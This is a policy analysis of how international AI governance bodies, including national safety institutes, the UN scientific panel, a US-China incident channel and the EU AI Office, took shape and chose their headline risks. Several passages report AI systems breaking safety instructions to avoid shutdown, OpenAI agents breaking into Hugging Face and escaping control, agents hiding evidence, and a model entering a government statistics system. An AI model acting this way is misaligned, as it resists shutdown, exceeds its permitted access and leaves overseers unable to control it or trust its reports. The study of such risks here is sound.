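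The projects fit that plan only in part, since most of them could belong to an institute in any country. The government had already selected eight in 2024, on subjects such as bias, privacy, auditing, explaining a model's decisions and making a trained model forget particular data. It added five in 2025. Three detect deepfakes, one develops a tool for finding security weaknesses in AI systems, and one examines gender bias in language models that advise farmers. The farming project combines access with safety, because a model that gives women worse advice than men fails on both.

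Another body, the government's translation programme Bhashini, does most of the work on language. Japan had handled disinformation in a similar way. The international network launched at the Seoul summit included Telugu and Kiswahili in its 2025 test of models' safeguards, although India was not a member at the time. Within a year, a summit that put safety first had led to the kind of local-language testing that New Delhi would ask companies for.

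India's budget shows its priorities more clearly than its list of projects does. The institute belongs to the "Safe and Trusted AI" part of the IndiaAI Mission, which the cabinet approved in March 2024 with about 104 billion rupees ($1.25 billion) over five years. The budget allotted roughly 205 million rupees ($2.5 million), or 0.2 per cent, to safe and trusted AI and 44 per cent to computing power. This split is what one would expect from a government that leads with access and growth. But the budget was approved nearly two years before the New Delhi summit, so the summit's theme and the small safety share probably both reflect what the Indian government already wanted.

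### The UN's scientific panel

In September 2024, world leaders promised a scientific panel on AI and a global dialogue as part of the Global Digital Compact. The UN General Assembly set up both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in a resolution titled *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025). The resolution requires the panel to assess existing research on the "opportunities, risks and impacts" of AI, and doesn't put any one risk first. The panel must write one summary report a year that is relevant to policy but doesn't prescribe it, and can also publish thematic briefs "as it deems necessary".

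The resolution restricts both bodies to the non-military domain, which leaves autonomous weapons to other forums. The limit also affects work on biology and chemistry. The panel explains in its first report that malicious uses of chemical and biological technologies fall outside its mandate insofar as they concern the military. It can and does warn that AI may help amateurs misuse biotechnology. The distinction is awkward because how much a model helps someone make a pathogen doesn't depend on whether that person works for a terrorist group or an army. This is one of the few cases where the wording of a founding document has visibly narrowed an institution's scientific work.

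The rules for choosing members covered geography and independence but did not reserve seats for any field. No more than two members could share a nationality or an employer, UN staff could not apply, and candidates had to disclose conflicts of interest. According to the United Nations' *FAQ* on the panel, more than 2,600 people from over 140 countries applied for the 40 places. The Secretary-General recommended 19 women and 21 men, and the General Assembly appointed them to three-year terms in February 2026.

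The resolution had passed by consensus, but the United States forced a vote on the panel's members. They were approved 117 to 2, according to a United Nations record, with the United States and Paraguay against and Tunisia and Ukraine abstaining. Star Tribune's *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* reported that America's allies in Europe and Asia voted in favour, as did Russia and China. American diplomats argued that the panel went beyond the UN's proper role. Within about a week, the United States endorsed the New Delhi declaration. It seems to have objected less to a broad agenda than to a standing body that might reach conclusions.

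The panel has very little money of its own. The General Assembly told the Secretary-General to support it from existing resources and invited donors to give more. The panel's first report acknowledges money and in-kind help from Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network but doesn't give amounts. By contrast, the weapons convention in Geneva, though small, can bill its members for its meetings. The panel's members serve in a personal capacity, and three people from United Nations University helped them draft and edit the report. The panel has no laboratory, and its mandate is to review other people's research.

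The UN panel has no headline risk and, as one would expect, its members come from varied fields. They include computer scientists, a philosopher of technology and a leading researcher on children's lives online. The members elected as co-chairs Yoshua Bengio, who also leads the International AI Safety Report, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Bengio is known for warning about loss of control and Ressa for warning about disinformation, so two of the rival headline risks each had a prominent advocate leading the panel.

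### From a balanced report to loss of control

The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, four months after its first meeting. The report covers seven areas, including the science of AI, health, jobs, security, culture and child safety. Much of it is about inequality. The United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, China has 15 per cent, and all other countries share the remaining 10 per cent. The panel argues that access to AI tools is not enough, because most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess the most capable models.

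Although the New Delhi summit led with access and growth, the central warning of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that safeguards cannot keep pace with what AI can do. The panel describes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and says that nobody has a reliable way to control highly autonomous systems. Xinhua's *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance* (2026) quotes Bengio saying at the launch that science "currently cannot guarantee" that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm.

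At that point, the panel was planning briefs on subjects such as the environment, child safety and whether existing rules on AI work. Two weeks later Hugging Face disclosed the break-in by OpenAI's agents, and the panel changed course, devoting its first brief, on 21 September, to that incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI announced the brief in *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), which explains that researchers had long expected loss of control to require three things: a goal the AI's makers did not intend, the ability to pursue it, and an environment that allowed it. In Bengio's view, all three had now come together outside a laboratory.

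The brief is more cautious than the announcement's title suggests. The most obvious lesson it draws is that people neglected basic cybersecurity. Its more serious concern is that current training methods may give agents aims that nobody intended, and that such agents may deliberately break safety rules and hide the evidence. It does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty as a sign that AI systems will stay controllable.

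This fits poorly with the theory that an institution follows its headline risk. The panel had no lead risk and most of its topics concerned society and development, yet its first brief was on the subject that Bletchley had made famous. A real incident probably mattered most, since the brief appeared two months to the day after OpenAI identified its models as the intruders. Bengio's role surely helped too, as did the resolution, which let the scientists choose the briefs. Space Daily's *UN panel aims for 'human control' of AI* (2026) reported that António Guterres, the UN Secretary-General, had told the New Delhi summit in February that the panel would help "make human control a technical reality", so its sponsors already had the subject in mind.

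### The Geneva dialogue

The resolution gave the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a clearer purpose than it gave the panel. Governments and others were to discuss how AI could support the UN's development goals and close digital divides. Safe, secure and trustworthy AI is the first of seven topics listed under that purpose, ahead of capacity gaps, human rights and open-source software.

The first dialogue took place in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. The United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance* reports delegations from 163 countries, and CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* reports that more than 60 ministers attended. Two days was too short to negotiate a communiqué, and none was required, so the co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, wrote a summary of what they had heard.

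According to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs saw four areas of emerging agreement: AI is promising for development if countries build capacity as well as access; divides in computing power, data and skills persist; human rights, and especially children, need protection; and no government or company can govern AI alone. None of the four mentions a catastrophic risk. CADE's *Civil society read‑out report on inaugural United Nations Global Dialogue* describes civil society groups' request for "red lines", including bans on AI that decides to use lethal force and AI that makes chemical, biological or nuclear threats worse. The four areas of agreement do not include these bans.

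EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026), an analysis by three legal scholars, looked for common ground in the delegations' statements. The EU, Australia and Uruguay wanted AI to respect human rights law, but the Group of 77 and China, the UN's main bloc of developing countries, did not mention human rights. Delegations often called for coordination but said little about which forum should prevent AI from endangering peace or security. The scholars thought governments might make commitments on only one recurring theme, access to the technology and the ability to govern it.

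The timing was unlucky for anyone who wanted to discuss control, because the dialogue closed nine days before Hugging Face disclosed the break-in. Delegates had the panel's report, which included a warning about safeguards, but they had it for less than a week.

### The argument over breadth

Supporters of the broader agenda can point to how many countries it attracts.

| Meeting | Main emphasis | Countries |
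|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | Misuse and loss of control | 28 agreed the declaration |
| Seoul ministers' meeting, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity | 27 agreed the statement |
| Paris, February 2025 | Inclusion and sustainability | About 60 signed |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | Access and growth | 87 endorsed |
| Geneva dialogue, July 2026 | Development and digital divides | 163 attended |

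These numbers overstate the effect of the theme. Britain deliberately kept the Bletchley guest list short, and every country it invited agreed to the declaration. It might have found many more signatories if it had invited more countries. The UN dialogue was open to all members, and attending did not commit them to anything. Britain's refusal to sign the Paris declaration also shows that a broad agenda can drive away a government that cares about security.

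A better argument for breadth is that countries have different problems. A minister in a country with no AI developer and few data centres has almost no influence over how OpenAI trains its agents, and so has good reason to think a summit on frontier AI is meant for other countries. The same minister can act on a health chatbot that gives bad advice in the local language. Access also matters for safety. Few countries have a safety institute, and a government cannot found one without computers and people who know how to test models. If programmes for sharing skills produce more testers, the network of institutes will eventually have more members. So far, though, the New Delhi projects have mostly put tools and guidance online, which trains testers slowly.

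The case against leading with access and growth is that earlier safety promises lapse when nobody puts them on the agenda. In Seoul, ministers had planned to bring proposals on thresholds for severe risk to the Paris summit, but the Paris statement contains no thresholds. Paris was also the deadline for sixteen companies to publish safety frameworks, and several had not done so when the summit opened. The governments noted the companies' commitments without asking who had kept them. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called the Paris summit a missed opportunity, a phrase that trade unions and rights groups had used about Bletchley for the opposite reason.

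A different headline probably would not have saved these promises. The Trump administration was three weeks old and hostile to new rules, and France could hardly have got American agreement to thresholds by calling the meeting a safety summit. Safety work also continued elsewhere. The network of institutes kept up its joint tests, the EU's rules for the most capable models took effect that August, and Britain's institute grew.

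Governments stopped using the summits to ask companies, in front of other governments, what they had done about their last set of promises. No domestic institute took over that role, and by July 2026 ministers had no summit process in which to ask OpenAI how its framework had applied to the agents that escaped. The UN dialogue may offer another chance. When it meets in New York on 3 and 4 May 2027, its new co-chairs, from South Korea and Saint Kitts and Nevis, must try to get governments to agree on priorities for international AI governance, with the panel's next annual report in front of them. The General Assembly can then decide, in its review of the Global Digital Compact, whether the panel and the dialogue continue in their present form.

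## Incidents and military AI: talks between the United States and China

The United States and China have discussed AI risks directly since May 2024, and the headline risk has changed at every main stage of the talks. The talks have led to one new procedure, a channel for the two governments to warn each other about AI incidents, but neither has published who will staff it or when to use it.

| Meeting | Who led | Headline risk | Record | What followed |
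|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva, May 2024 | Security, technology and foreign ministry officials | Risks of advanced AI in general | Separate summaries that disagreed | No second round |
| Lima, November 2024 | Biden and Xi | AI in decisions to use nuclear weapons | Separate summaries that matched | No body or procedure |
| New York and Washington, September 2026 | Bessent and He, then Trump and Xi | AI incidents | Separate statements | Incident channel; another round planned for November |
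| Shenzhen, November 2026 | Trump and Xi | AI in major military decisions | Mainly an American television interview | No known procedure |

### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and China's president, Xi Jinping, agreed to hold talks on AI when they met in California in November 2023. The talks took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Tarun Chhabra of the National Security Council and Seth Center of the State Department led the American delegation. Yang Tao, head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese delegation, which also included officials responsible for science, industry and the internet.

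The agenda was the risks of advanced AI in general, but according to the two governments' separate summaries, the Americans raised the misuse of AI, including by China, and the Chinese objected to American restrictions on their AI industry. The governments issued no joint text, and their delegations did not meet again while Biden was president.

The presidents were more specific in Lima that November, affirming that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their summaries. The promise was easy for the United States, whose nuclear policy had required human involvement since 2022. The presidents did not set up a body to work out the details, and neither country can check the software in the other's nuclear command.

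The danger they chose may also be overrated. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* casts doubt on it, while acknowledging that it has come up at the UN, in Congress and at several US-China summits. Lima is still a useful case because no institution followed, even though the two governments agreed on both the risk and the wording.

### The agreement on incidents

The next talks had different leaders and a different purpose. During Donald Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two countries would set up a protocol for AI safety. According to CNBC's *U.S. can hold AI talks with China* (2026), he said they could talk because the United States was "in the lead". That is a fragile basis for cooperation, since a stronger Chinese model could end that lead.

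China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reported that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier, He Lifeng, discussed AI during trade talks in New York on 20 September. The American trade representative, Jamieson Greer, also took part. China's commerce ministry later called this the first AI dialogue under the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026).

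Xi then made a state visit to Washington, which ended on 25 September. *Before the first AI crisis* (Kelly, Mishra and Murphy, 2026) noted at the time that the presidents had finished without a formal agreement on AI, although American officials had announced plans for an incident line beforehand. By 26 September, both governments had published statements that included the incident line.

Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) gives the Chinese version, which describes a dialogue on "AI-related risks and benefits", with the next round in November, and a communication channel for AI-related incidents. According to *US, China agree on AI incident channel* (2026), the White House called the dialogue a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and promised the next exchange "by November". The White House also said the two leaders had agreed to use the term "super intelligence",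 according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), but the Chinese statement kept "AI".

The governments agreed to sign a separate memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) called China's one-page account of the summit light on details.

The July break-in at Hugging Face probably explains why the September agreement was about incidents. It cannot have prompted the talks themselves, because Bessent had announced the safety protocol two months earlier. Even before that, an article published in Lawfare soon after the Geneva talks had proposed a hotline for both civilian and military AI.

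The headline risk explains the choice of negotiators less well. Concern about escaped AI agents should have brought in computer security officials, and the Geneva talks had included people closer to that background. Bessent and He were in charge this time because they were already negotiating a trade truce. They still agreed on a procedure, which the specialists in Geneva had not done. Their authority and the approaching summit seem to have mattered more than their knowledge of AI.

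### Shenzhen and the November dialogue

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, during a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders. The fullest account of what they agreed about AI is Bessent's CNBC interview the next day, which Reuters reported in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (AsiaOne, 2026).

Bessent gave two versions of the understanding. He first said that people should be involved in "any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not be autonomous in major military actions. He later gave a much narrower version, that no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved. Navies have long used guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles, because a person may react too slowly. A rule covering any military decision could forbid these guns, while a rule about launching major operations would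 allow them and could also let a drone choose its own targets once a general had approved the operation.

A headline in Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) describes Xi's position in Shenzhen more broadly, as a call for both countries to always keep AI under human control. He had used almost the same words in Washington, according to ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026). The wording could refer to weapons, runaway AI agents or both. Nine days after the meeting, Udinmwen noted in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) that neither government had explained how the understanding would work.

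The understanding also had no visible effect on the UN's weapons talks, where the parties dropped the word "negotiate" from their mandate two days later. A principle that two presidents can state in an interview is much easier to accept than a treaty that defines its terms.

Neither government appears to have reported by 5 December that the AI dialogue planned for November took place. In October a reporter asked the Chinese foreign ministry when the dialogue would be held and whether senior officials would attend. According to Wallstreetcn's *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？*, spokesperson Mao Ning referred the question to the responsible department without naming it. The governments had still not announced a date on 17 November. A week later, after the Shenzhen summit, the Caixin article still described the dialogue as due that month.

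The promised exchange now seems more likely to have been delayed than held in secret, because China's commerce ministry confirmed the New York talks within four days. Officials may instead have counted the presidents' conversation in Shenzhen as the exchange. The presidents have another chance to discuss AI at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December.

### What an incident channel needs

Most proposals are modeled on the hotline that Washington and Moscow set up in 1963, after diplomatic messages had moved dangerously slowly during the Cuban missile crisis. The Lawfare article recalls that the Soviet embassy in Washington depended on a telegraph messenger. But both leaders knew there were missiles in Cuba and whose they were. In the days before OpenAI identified its own models as the intruders at Hugging Face, American officials might not have known who was responsible, so even a perfect telephone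 line to Beijing might not have helped.

Besides a communications line, an AI incident channel needs a definition of an incident, a threshold for alerts, staff who answer at any hour, and technical experts who can assess reports. The governments also need to agree on what happens after an alert.

| Requirement | What was public by early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Shared definition of an incident | Nothing |
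| Threshold for an alert | Bessent's word "serious" |
| Deadline | A promise of prompt warnings, with no number of hours |
| Staff | Accounts of an open line between Bessent and He |
| Technical assessors | Nothing |
| Steps after an alert | Nothing |

Some of these details may exist in private, but a Chinese article suggests that the governments had yet to settle them in October. The article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, appeared on 玉渊谭天, a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster. In it, a person involved in the Chinese negotiations said the two countries planned to work on specific problems in November. The problems listed include what counts as a major risk, which incidents to report, how quickly to report them, what information to share, and what to do if a government fails to report.

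A shared definition of loss of control looks achievable. The Chinese article refers to models that escape or get out of control, which is close to the American agencies' definition of a control incident. Misuse would be harder to agree on. Bessent complained in November about "dangerous" Chinese models being used in cyberattacks, but Beijing is unlikely to accept responsibility for everything a foreign criminal does with a downloaded model.

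Deciding when a country should take an incident to other governments is difficult, even if the incident clearly meets the definition. Gomez, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*, found that no working criteria existed for this decision. They propose a common framework for making it that would leave each government free to choose its response.

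The 2026 Hugging Face break-in involved American models and an American company, so a rule based on harm to the other country would not have required Washington to tell Beijing, but a rule based on new kinds of danger would have. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) describes a second case, in which an OpenAI model got into non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June. OpenAI found no evidence that the model had reached individual patients' records. The incident crossed a border and involved a government system, but the system was Australia's, and Australia is not part of a channel between Washington and Beijing.

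Brookings' *Steps toward AI governance* lists several criteria for deciding which AI-related military crises to deal with first, such as how severely they would affect civilians, how likely they are and how soon the technology will be ready. These criteria can conflict. A mistake in nuclear command would be far more severe than a drone hitting the wrong vehicle, but much less likely.

*US, China should treat AI risk like a pathogen, not a missile* (Yang, 2026) describes the channel as an open line between Bessent and He, with no standing technical body behind it. One advantage is that each man can reach his president quickly. But they also negotiate tariffs with each other, and He might suspect that a warning from Bessent about a dangerous model was a bargaining tactic. Neither government has named a technical institution to advise them. The American testing centre would be an obvious choice,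 though it is short of money and leadership.

Existing communication lines between the two countries have a poor record. Logogram's *A U.S.-China Communication Channel on AI Incidents* notes that calls went unanswered after the American bombing of China's embassy in Belgrade in 1999 and after two military aircraft collided near Hainan in 2001. China also did not use the defence telephone link during the 2022 crisis over Nancy Pelosi's visit to Taiwan or the 2023 balloon incident. A call on that link requires 48 hours' notice, which is too long if an AI agent is moving through a power company's network.

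In *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, Godek and Elmgren recommend regular meetings with a narrow scope. Their precedent is the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement of 1998, under which U.S. and Chinese officers discuss dangerous encounters at sea and in the air. Regular meetings would let technical staff agree on terms before they needed them, but would not guarantee contact in a crisis. China suspended the maritime talks after Nancy Pelosi visited Taiwan in 2022 and did not resume them until 2024.

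Keeping civilian and military lines separate creates a further problem. If an American model escaped its developer's control and broke into a Chinese electricity company, the Chinese armed forces might mistake the accident for an attack. Christopher LaRoche, cited by EconoTimes, warns of this kind of misunderstanding. The treasury secretary might be trying to explain the accident on one line while officers on the other prepared for a conflict.

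### Pathogens and missiles

Yang argues that people have judged the September agreement by the wrong standard. The Cold War hotline suited nuclear weapons, which a handful of states keep in known places under a chain of command. AI capabilities spread much more widely. On OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers use many companies' models, Chinese models went from a small share of traffic in February to a majority by September. Yang thinks Washington and Beijing should have built an early-warning system for AI, more like the systems used to monitor disease.

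The International Health Regulations, which governments revised in 2005 after the SARS outbreak, show what that could involve. Each country has an office that the World Health Organization (WHO) can reach at any hour. A country must notify the WHO within 24 hours of assessing an unfamiliar outbreak if the outbreak meets at least two of four criteria: it has a serious effect on public health, it is unusual or unexpected, it carries a significant risk of international spread, and it carries a significant risk of restrictions on travel or trade. The WHO can also follow up reports from doctors or journalists and ask the government to confirm them.

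A similar test for AI would probably have covered both of the year's awkward cases. Both were unusual. The Hugging Face break-in involved agents loose on the internet that could easily have crossed borders, and in the Medicare incident the model did enter another country's system. Under such a rule, a central body would have received a report of each incident, and governments outside the US-China channel could have learned from the reports.

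Shared reporting would also create a record of cases. Though it doesn't mention disease, the Chinese article on the November agenda argues that without reports there are no cases to study and no way to see how the risk is changing. So the idea already has some support in Beijing.

But AI incidents are harder to observe than outbreaks. A doctor can notice an unfamiliar illness without a company's help, while evidence about an AI agent is often hidden in its developer's records, as it was in Anthropic's July cases. International surveillance would therefore depend on national laws requiring companies to look for and report incidents. Bills to require this were still pending in Congress.

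Sharing the details can also do harm. A virus's genetic sequence helps laboratories make tests and vaccines. Details of how a model escaped might likewise help developers fix the weakness, but they could also help an attacker or reveal a company's methods to competitors. Kyle Chan of Brookings, also cited by EconoTimes, suggests starting with limited exchanges of technical information that reveal nothing sensitive. This seems sensible, though a warning with no technical detail may be too vague to act on.

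Disease surveillance has not been free of politics either. China was slow to report SARS in 2003, and governments still argue about what it disclosed in the first weeks of COVID-19. The United States left the WHO, the world's main disease surveillance body, in January 2026 and then voted against the UN's scientific panel on AI. The same administration was therefore unlikely to found a similar surveillance body for AI that September.

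The comparison with pathogens also offers little guidance on weapons. Presidents can order their generals to keep a person involved in a nuclear launch, and a direct line could help them explain a military accident. For AI agents and downloadable models, shared reporting would be much more useful than a hotline. The two governments need both, and the pathogen framing is most valuable as a criticism of relying on a hotline alone.

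### China's safety institute

The technical people for such a system could come from the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which Chinese experts launched in February 2025 at an event alongside the Paris summit. It is a network of existing institutions, including Tsinghua University, the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, the Shanghai Qi Zhi Institute and the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology, a research body under the industry ministry.

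The association presents itself as China's counterpart to the foreign safety institutes, and one of its main purposes is to represent China in discussions with them. Its English name puts safety before development, while its Chinese name puts development first. That fits a body that addresses both foreign researchers who want to discuss risk and a Chinese government that wants growth.

Diplomacy seems to have been the main reason for creating the association. In late 2024 China was outside the international network of safety institutes, and it had many capable laboratories but no single body to send to meetings with those institutes. Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, and the computer scientist Andrew Yao took part in the launch. Foreign institutions therefore probably influenced the association's form more than any headline risk did, and certainly more than the Paris summit's theme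 of access and growth.

The association has no publicly known budget of its own, so its funding cannot be compared with that of the British or American institute. It also does not appear to test models under its own name, though its members do. In July 2025 the Shanghai AI Laboratory published tests of leading models for help with cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons, and for deception and self-replication. These subjects are close to those Britain's institute chose in 2023, which suggests that technical staff in the two countries could understand each other's reports.

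The Chinese government has not announced a role for the association in the incident channel. The trade negotiators still handle the channel, and their other business makes cooperation harder. In the week of the Shenzhen summit, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips, including chips in data centres abroad. After the Washington summit, ABC News quoted Sarah Kreps of Cornell University, who thought both countries wanted to avoid a catastrophe but also valued AI for global competition, which made it "very difficult to take aggressive action together".

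## Does the headline risk explain the differences?

The headline risk has had more influence on what these institutions study than on their size or powers. Another case, the EU AI Office, helps separate the influence of the headline risk from other causes. The office is part of the European Commission, enforces a law and can fine AI companies.

| Body | Headline risk | Wording carried into the mandate | Money | Host and expertise | Powers | When the headline changed |
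|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Geneva weapons talks | Autonomous weapons | Close match, but the same states wrote both | About $1.34 million for 2026 | Disarmament diplomats and lawyers | None over weapons | Kept its subject; states opened separate talks on military AI |
| Japan's institute | Disinformation, in the G7 talks | None at first | Unclear | Economy ministry's computer security agency | Advisory | Followed Bletchley more than the G7 |
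| British institute | Misuse and loss of control | Close match | £66 million a year, plus £120 million promised in 2026 | New team in the technology ministry | Voluntary access | New name; bias dropped, most research continued |
| American institute | Weapons, cyberattacks and, at first, loss of control | Close match with domestic orders | About $10 million a year | Standards agency, helped by weapons laboratories | Voluntary access | New names and tasks, same budget |
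| French institute | Access and growth | None | No separate budget | Four existing technical bodies | Supports regulators | No clear test yet |
| Indian institute | Access and growth | Partial | About $2.5 million over five years | Universities and other partners | Advisory | No clear test yet |
| UN scientific panel | None | None to carry | Existing UN funds and donations | 40 experts from varied fields | Reviews research | Turned to loss of control after the July 2026 break-in |
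| US-China channel | AI incidents | Close match | None published | Trade negotiators | Warnings only | Earlier headlines produced no procedure |
| EU AI Office | Misuse and loss of control, among others | Phrases from Bletchley and the G7 in the law's preamble | €46.5 million to start | European Commission, 145 staff | Access to models, fines, recalls | Kept loss of control after Paris |

### The host ministry

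Britain and the United States agreed to the same text at Bletchley and announced their institutes within a week of each other, so the wording of that text can't explain why the British institute has about eight times as much funding a year.

The host agency explains the American institute's working methods better than it explains the institute's size, because a standards agency can run a large programme if someone pays for it. Control of the money probably matters more to size. Congress decides the American institute's funding year by year, as the Centre for Future Generations pointed out, while British ministers could promise the British institute funding until 2030. The think tank also attributed the British institute's speed to Rishi Sunak's strong support.

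In Japan, one ministry ran the G7 talks on disinformation, but a different part of the government hosted the safety institute, and the institute's first task list left disinformation out. Both worked under the same diplomatic priorities, so the host's existing work probably explains the omission.

Britain is the main counter-example. Its technology ministry had almost no frontier AI expertise before the Taskforce began hiring, so existing skills can hardly have determined the institute's research. Ministers chose the subject and then hired people who could work on it. A headline risk may therefore matter most where a government starts with almost no expertise, and much less where it gives the work to an agency that already has experts.

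### Bodies that came first

Several institutions have origins that predate the summits that supposedly shaped them. The Commission proposed the EU's AI Act, which its AI Office enforces, in 2021, and Britain announced its Taskforce in April 2023. These earlier origins affected the two bodies differently. Britain narrowed the Taskforce's work to safety, while the Commission gave the AI Office a safety institute's duties on top of enforcing the Act.

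The Centre for Future Generations thought this made the office a poor safety institute. In September 2024, more than 100 days after its launch, the office still had no chief scientist or head of its AI safety unit. The British Taskforce had hired prominent researchers within its first 81 days. The comparison is a little harsh, because the office also had to implement a complicated law. But it suggests that a new headline risk has less effect on an older body that already has a job it can't drop.

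### Changes of government

Britain changed its governing party in July 2024 and the United States in January 2025, and each renamed its institute within a year of the change. The British institute kept three of its four founding priorities unchanged under the new name. The fourth, societal impacts, lost only its work on bias, which had barely begun.

The American institute's task list changed more than the British one's, probably because of party politics. Donald Trump had campaigned on repealing Joe Biden's AI order, whereas the Labour Party did not object to the British institute. Labour had promised binding rules for companies making the most advanced models, but more than two years after the party took office, the institute still relied on companies to give it access voluntarily.

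### Incidents

All these institutions learned of the July 2026 break-ins at about the same time, so their responses are easy to compare. American agencies wrote guidance, the UN panel published a brief, the US and China agreed to warn each other, and the EU AI Office demanded information.

The incidents explain the renewed attention to loss of control better than any summit does, because the last summit in the Bletchley series had ended five months earlier. They don't explain the differences between the responses, which depended on what each institution could already do. Incidents of this kind also can't explain the founding of the first institutes in 2023, because nothing comparable had happened by then.

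### Access to the systems

Companies let Britain's institute test their models, but armed forces have not offered the diplomats in Geneva similar access. This difference in access explains better than the choice of headline risk why only one of the two subjects has a testing body.

Access can also result from an institution's work. Some companies told the Centre for Future Generations that they chose to work with the British institute because it did the best work, not because it was first. Its expertise therefore helped it get access, which would have helped it gain more expertise.

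A voluntary arrangement leaves testers dependent on the companies they test. Iyer's *From Safety to Innovation* (2024), a summary of the research on these institutes, raises the concern of "regulatory capture", in which an oversight body comes to serve the industry it oversees. Companies can also refuse, as Anthropic reportedly did with the British institute in September 2026.

The need for company consent may favour testing for some risks over others. A developer benefits when officials with secret knowledge of pathogens test its model, because it can't easily run such tests itself. A test for illegal discrimination is less attractive, since the result could help someone sue the developer. No company seems to have given this as a reason, but it would fit the British institute's early results, which covered weapons and hacking but not bias.

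### Legal tradition and the EU's AI Act

The EU and Britain both agreed to the Bletchley Declaration, but only the EU gave its testers the powers of a regulator. Legal tradition is part of the reason. The Commission modelled the AI Act on EU product-safety law, with stricter rules for riskier uses. Britain's choice owed less to tradition, since Sunak's government had just given the communications regulator, Ofcom, power to fine online platforms. It could have done something similar for AI models but decided not to.

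The Commission set up its AI Office by a decision of 24 January 2024 (OECD, *EU AI Office*, 2026), about six months before the Act came into force. The Act's original categories did not suit general-purpose models, which people can use for almost anything, so legislators wrote separate rules for them.

The strictest of these rules are for models with "systemic risk". Such a risk must be specific to capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must also have a significant effect on the EU market and be able to spread widely through the products and services that use the model. The law presumes that a model qualifies if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the reporting threshold in Biden's order. Its developer must then:

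- evaluate the model, including by trying to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks
- document and report serious incidents
- protect the model against theft and attack

Legislators agreed on the Act in December 2023, a month after Bletchley, and borrowed from the recent summits in its preamble. The passage that explains systemic risk, published by the European Commission as *Recital 110*, shares a run of fifteen words with the Bletchley Declaration, including "unintended issues of control relating to alignment with human intent". Most of the rest comes from the G7's Hiroshima code, according to *Human Rights are Universal, Not Optional* by Lazaro Cabrera, Caroli and Harris (2025). Caroli helped to write the Act as an adviser in the European Parliament.

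No other case has such a specific match between a communiqué and a founding document. The EU had agreed to both international texts but hosted neither meeting, so this match is better evidence than one between a British summit and a British institute. But it doesn't show that the summits caused the law to cover advanced models. The Parliament had already voted for rules on these models in June 2023, and a recital helps courts interpret a law but doesn't create duties.

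### How four risks reached the top of the list

The borrowed wording gained practical force through a code of practice, a voluntary guide to complying with the Act. The Act requires the code to take account of international approaches. Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a copy of the relevant part of the code, shows that the drafters cited this requirement when they chose four risks that signatories must always assess:

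- **Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.** A model could make attacks or accidents much easier or more damaging.
- **Loss of control.** This could come from models that deceive people, copy themselves or resist changes to their goals.
- **Cyber offence.** A model could enable large and sophisticated cyberattacks.
- **Harmful manipulation.** Persuasion or deception could distort the beliefs or behaviour of large populations or important decision-makers.

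CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that a company must estimate how likely and severe each risk is, decide whether it is acceptable, and if not, reduce it and assess it again.

The preamble mentions more dangers than these four, and the drafters treated the others differently.

| Concern in the Act's preamble | Place in the final code |
|---|---|
| Weapons of mass destruction | Always assessed |
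| Problems of control; models that copy themselves | Always assessed, as loss of control |
| Hacking | Always assessed, as cyber offence |
| Disinformation | Partly covered by harmful manipulation |
| Discrimination; loss of privacy | Examples of other risks to consider |
| Interference with physical systems | Possible source of a systemic risk |
| Chain reactions | Characteristic that can help make a risk systemic |

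Nearly 1,000 participants helped draft the code. *Regulating General Purpose AI in the EU* (Torchio and Goodgeri, 2025) reports that the first draft named six systemic risks. The second, in December 2024, separated the main risks from "additional risks for consideration". The third, in March 2025, made the additional list optional, and that list included discrimination, privacy and threats to democracy. Torchio and Goodgeri date the downgrading of discrimination to the second draft, while Lazaro Cabrera and her co-authors date it to the third, but both accounts place it before the final code.

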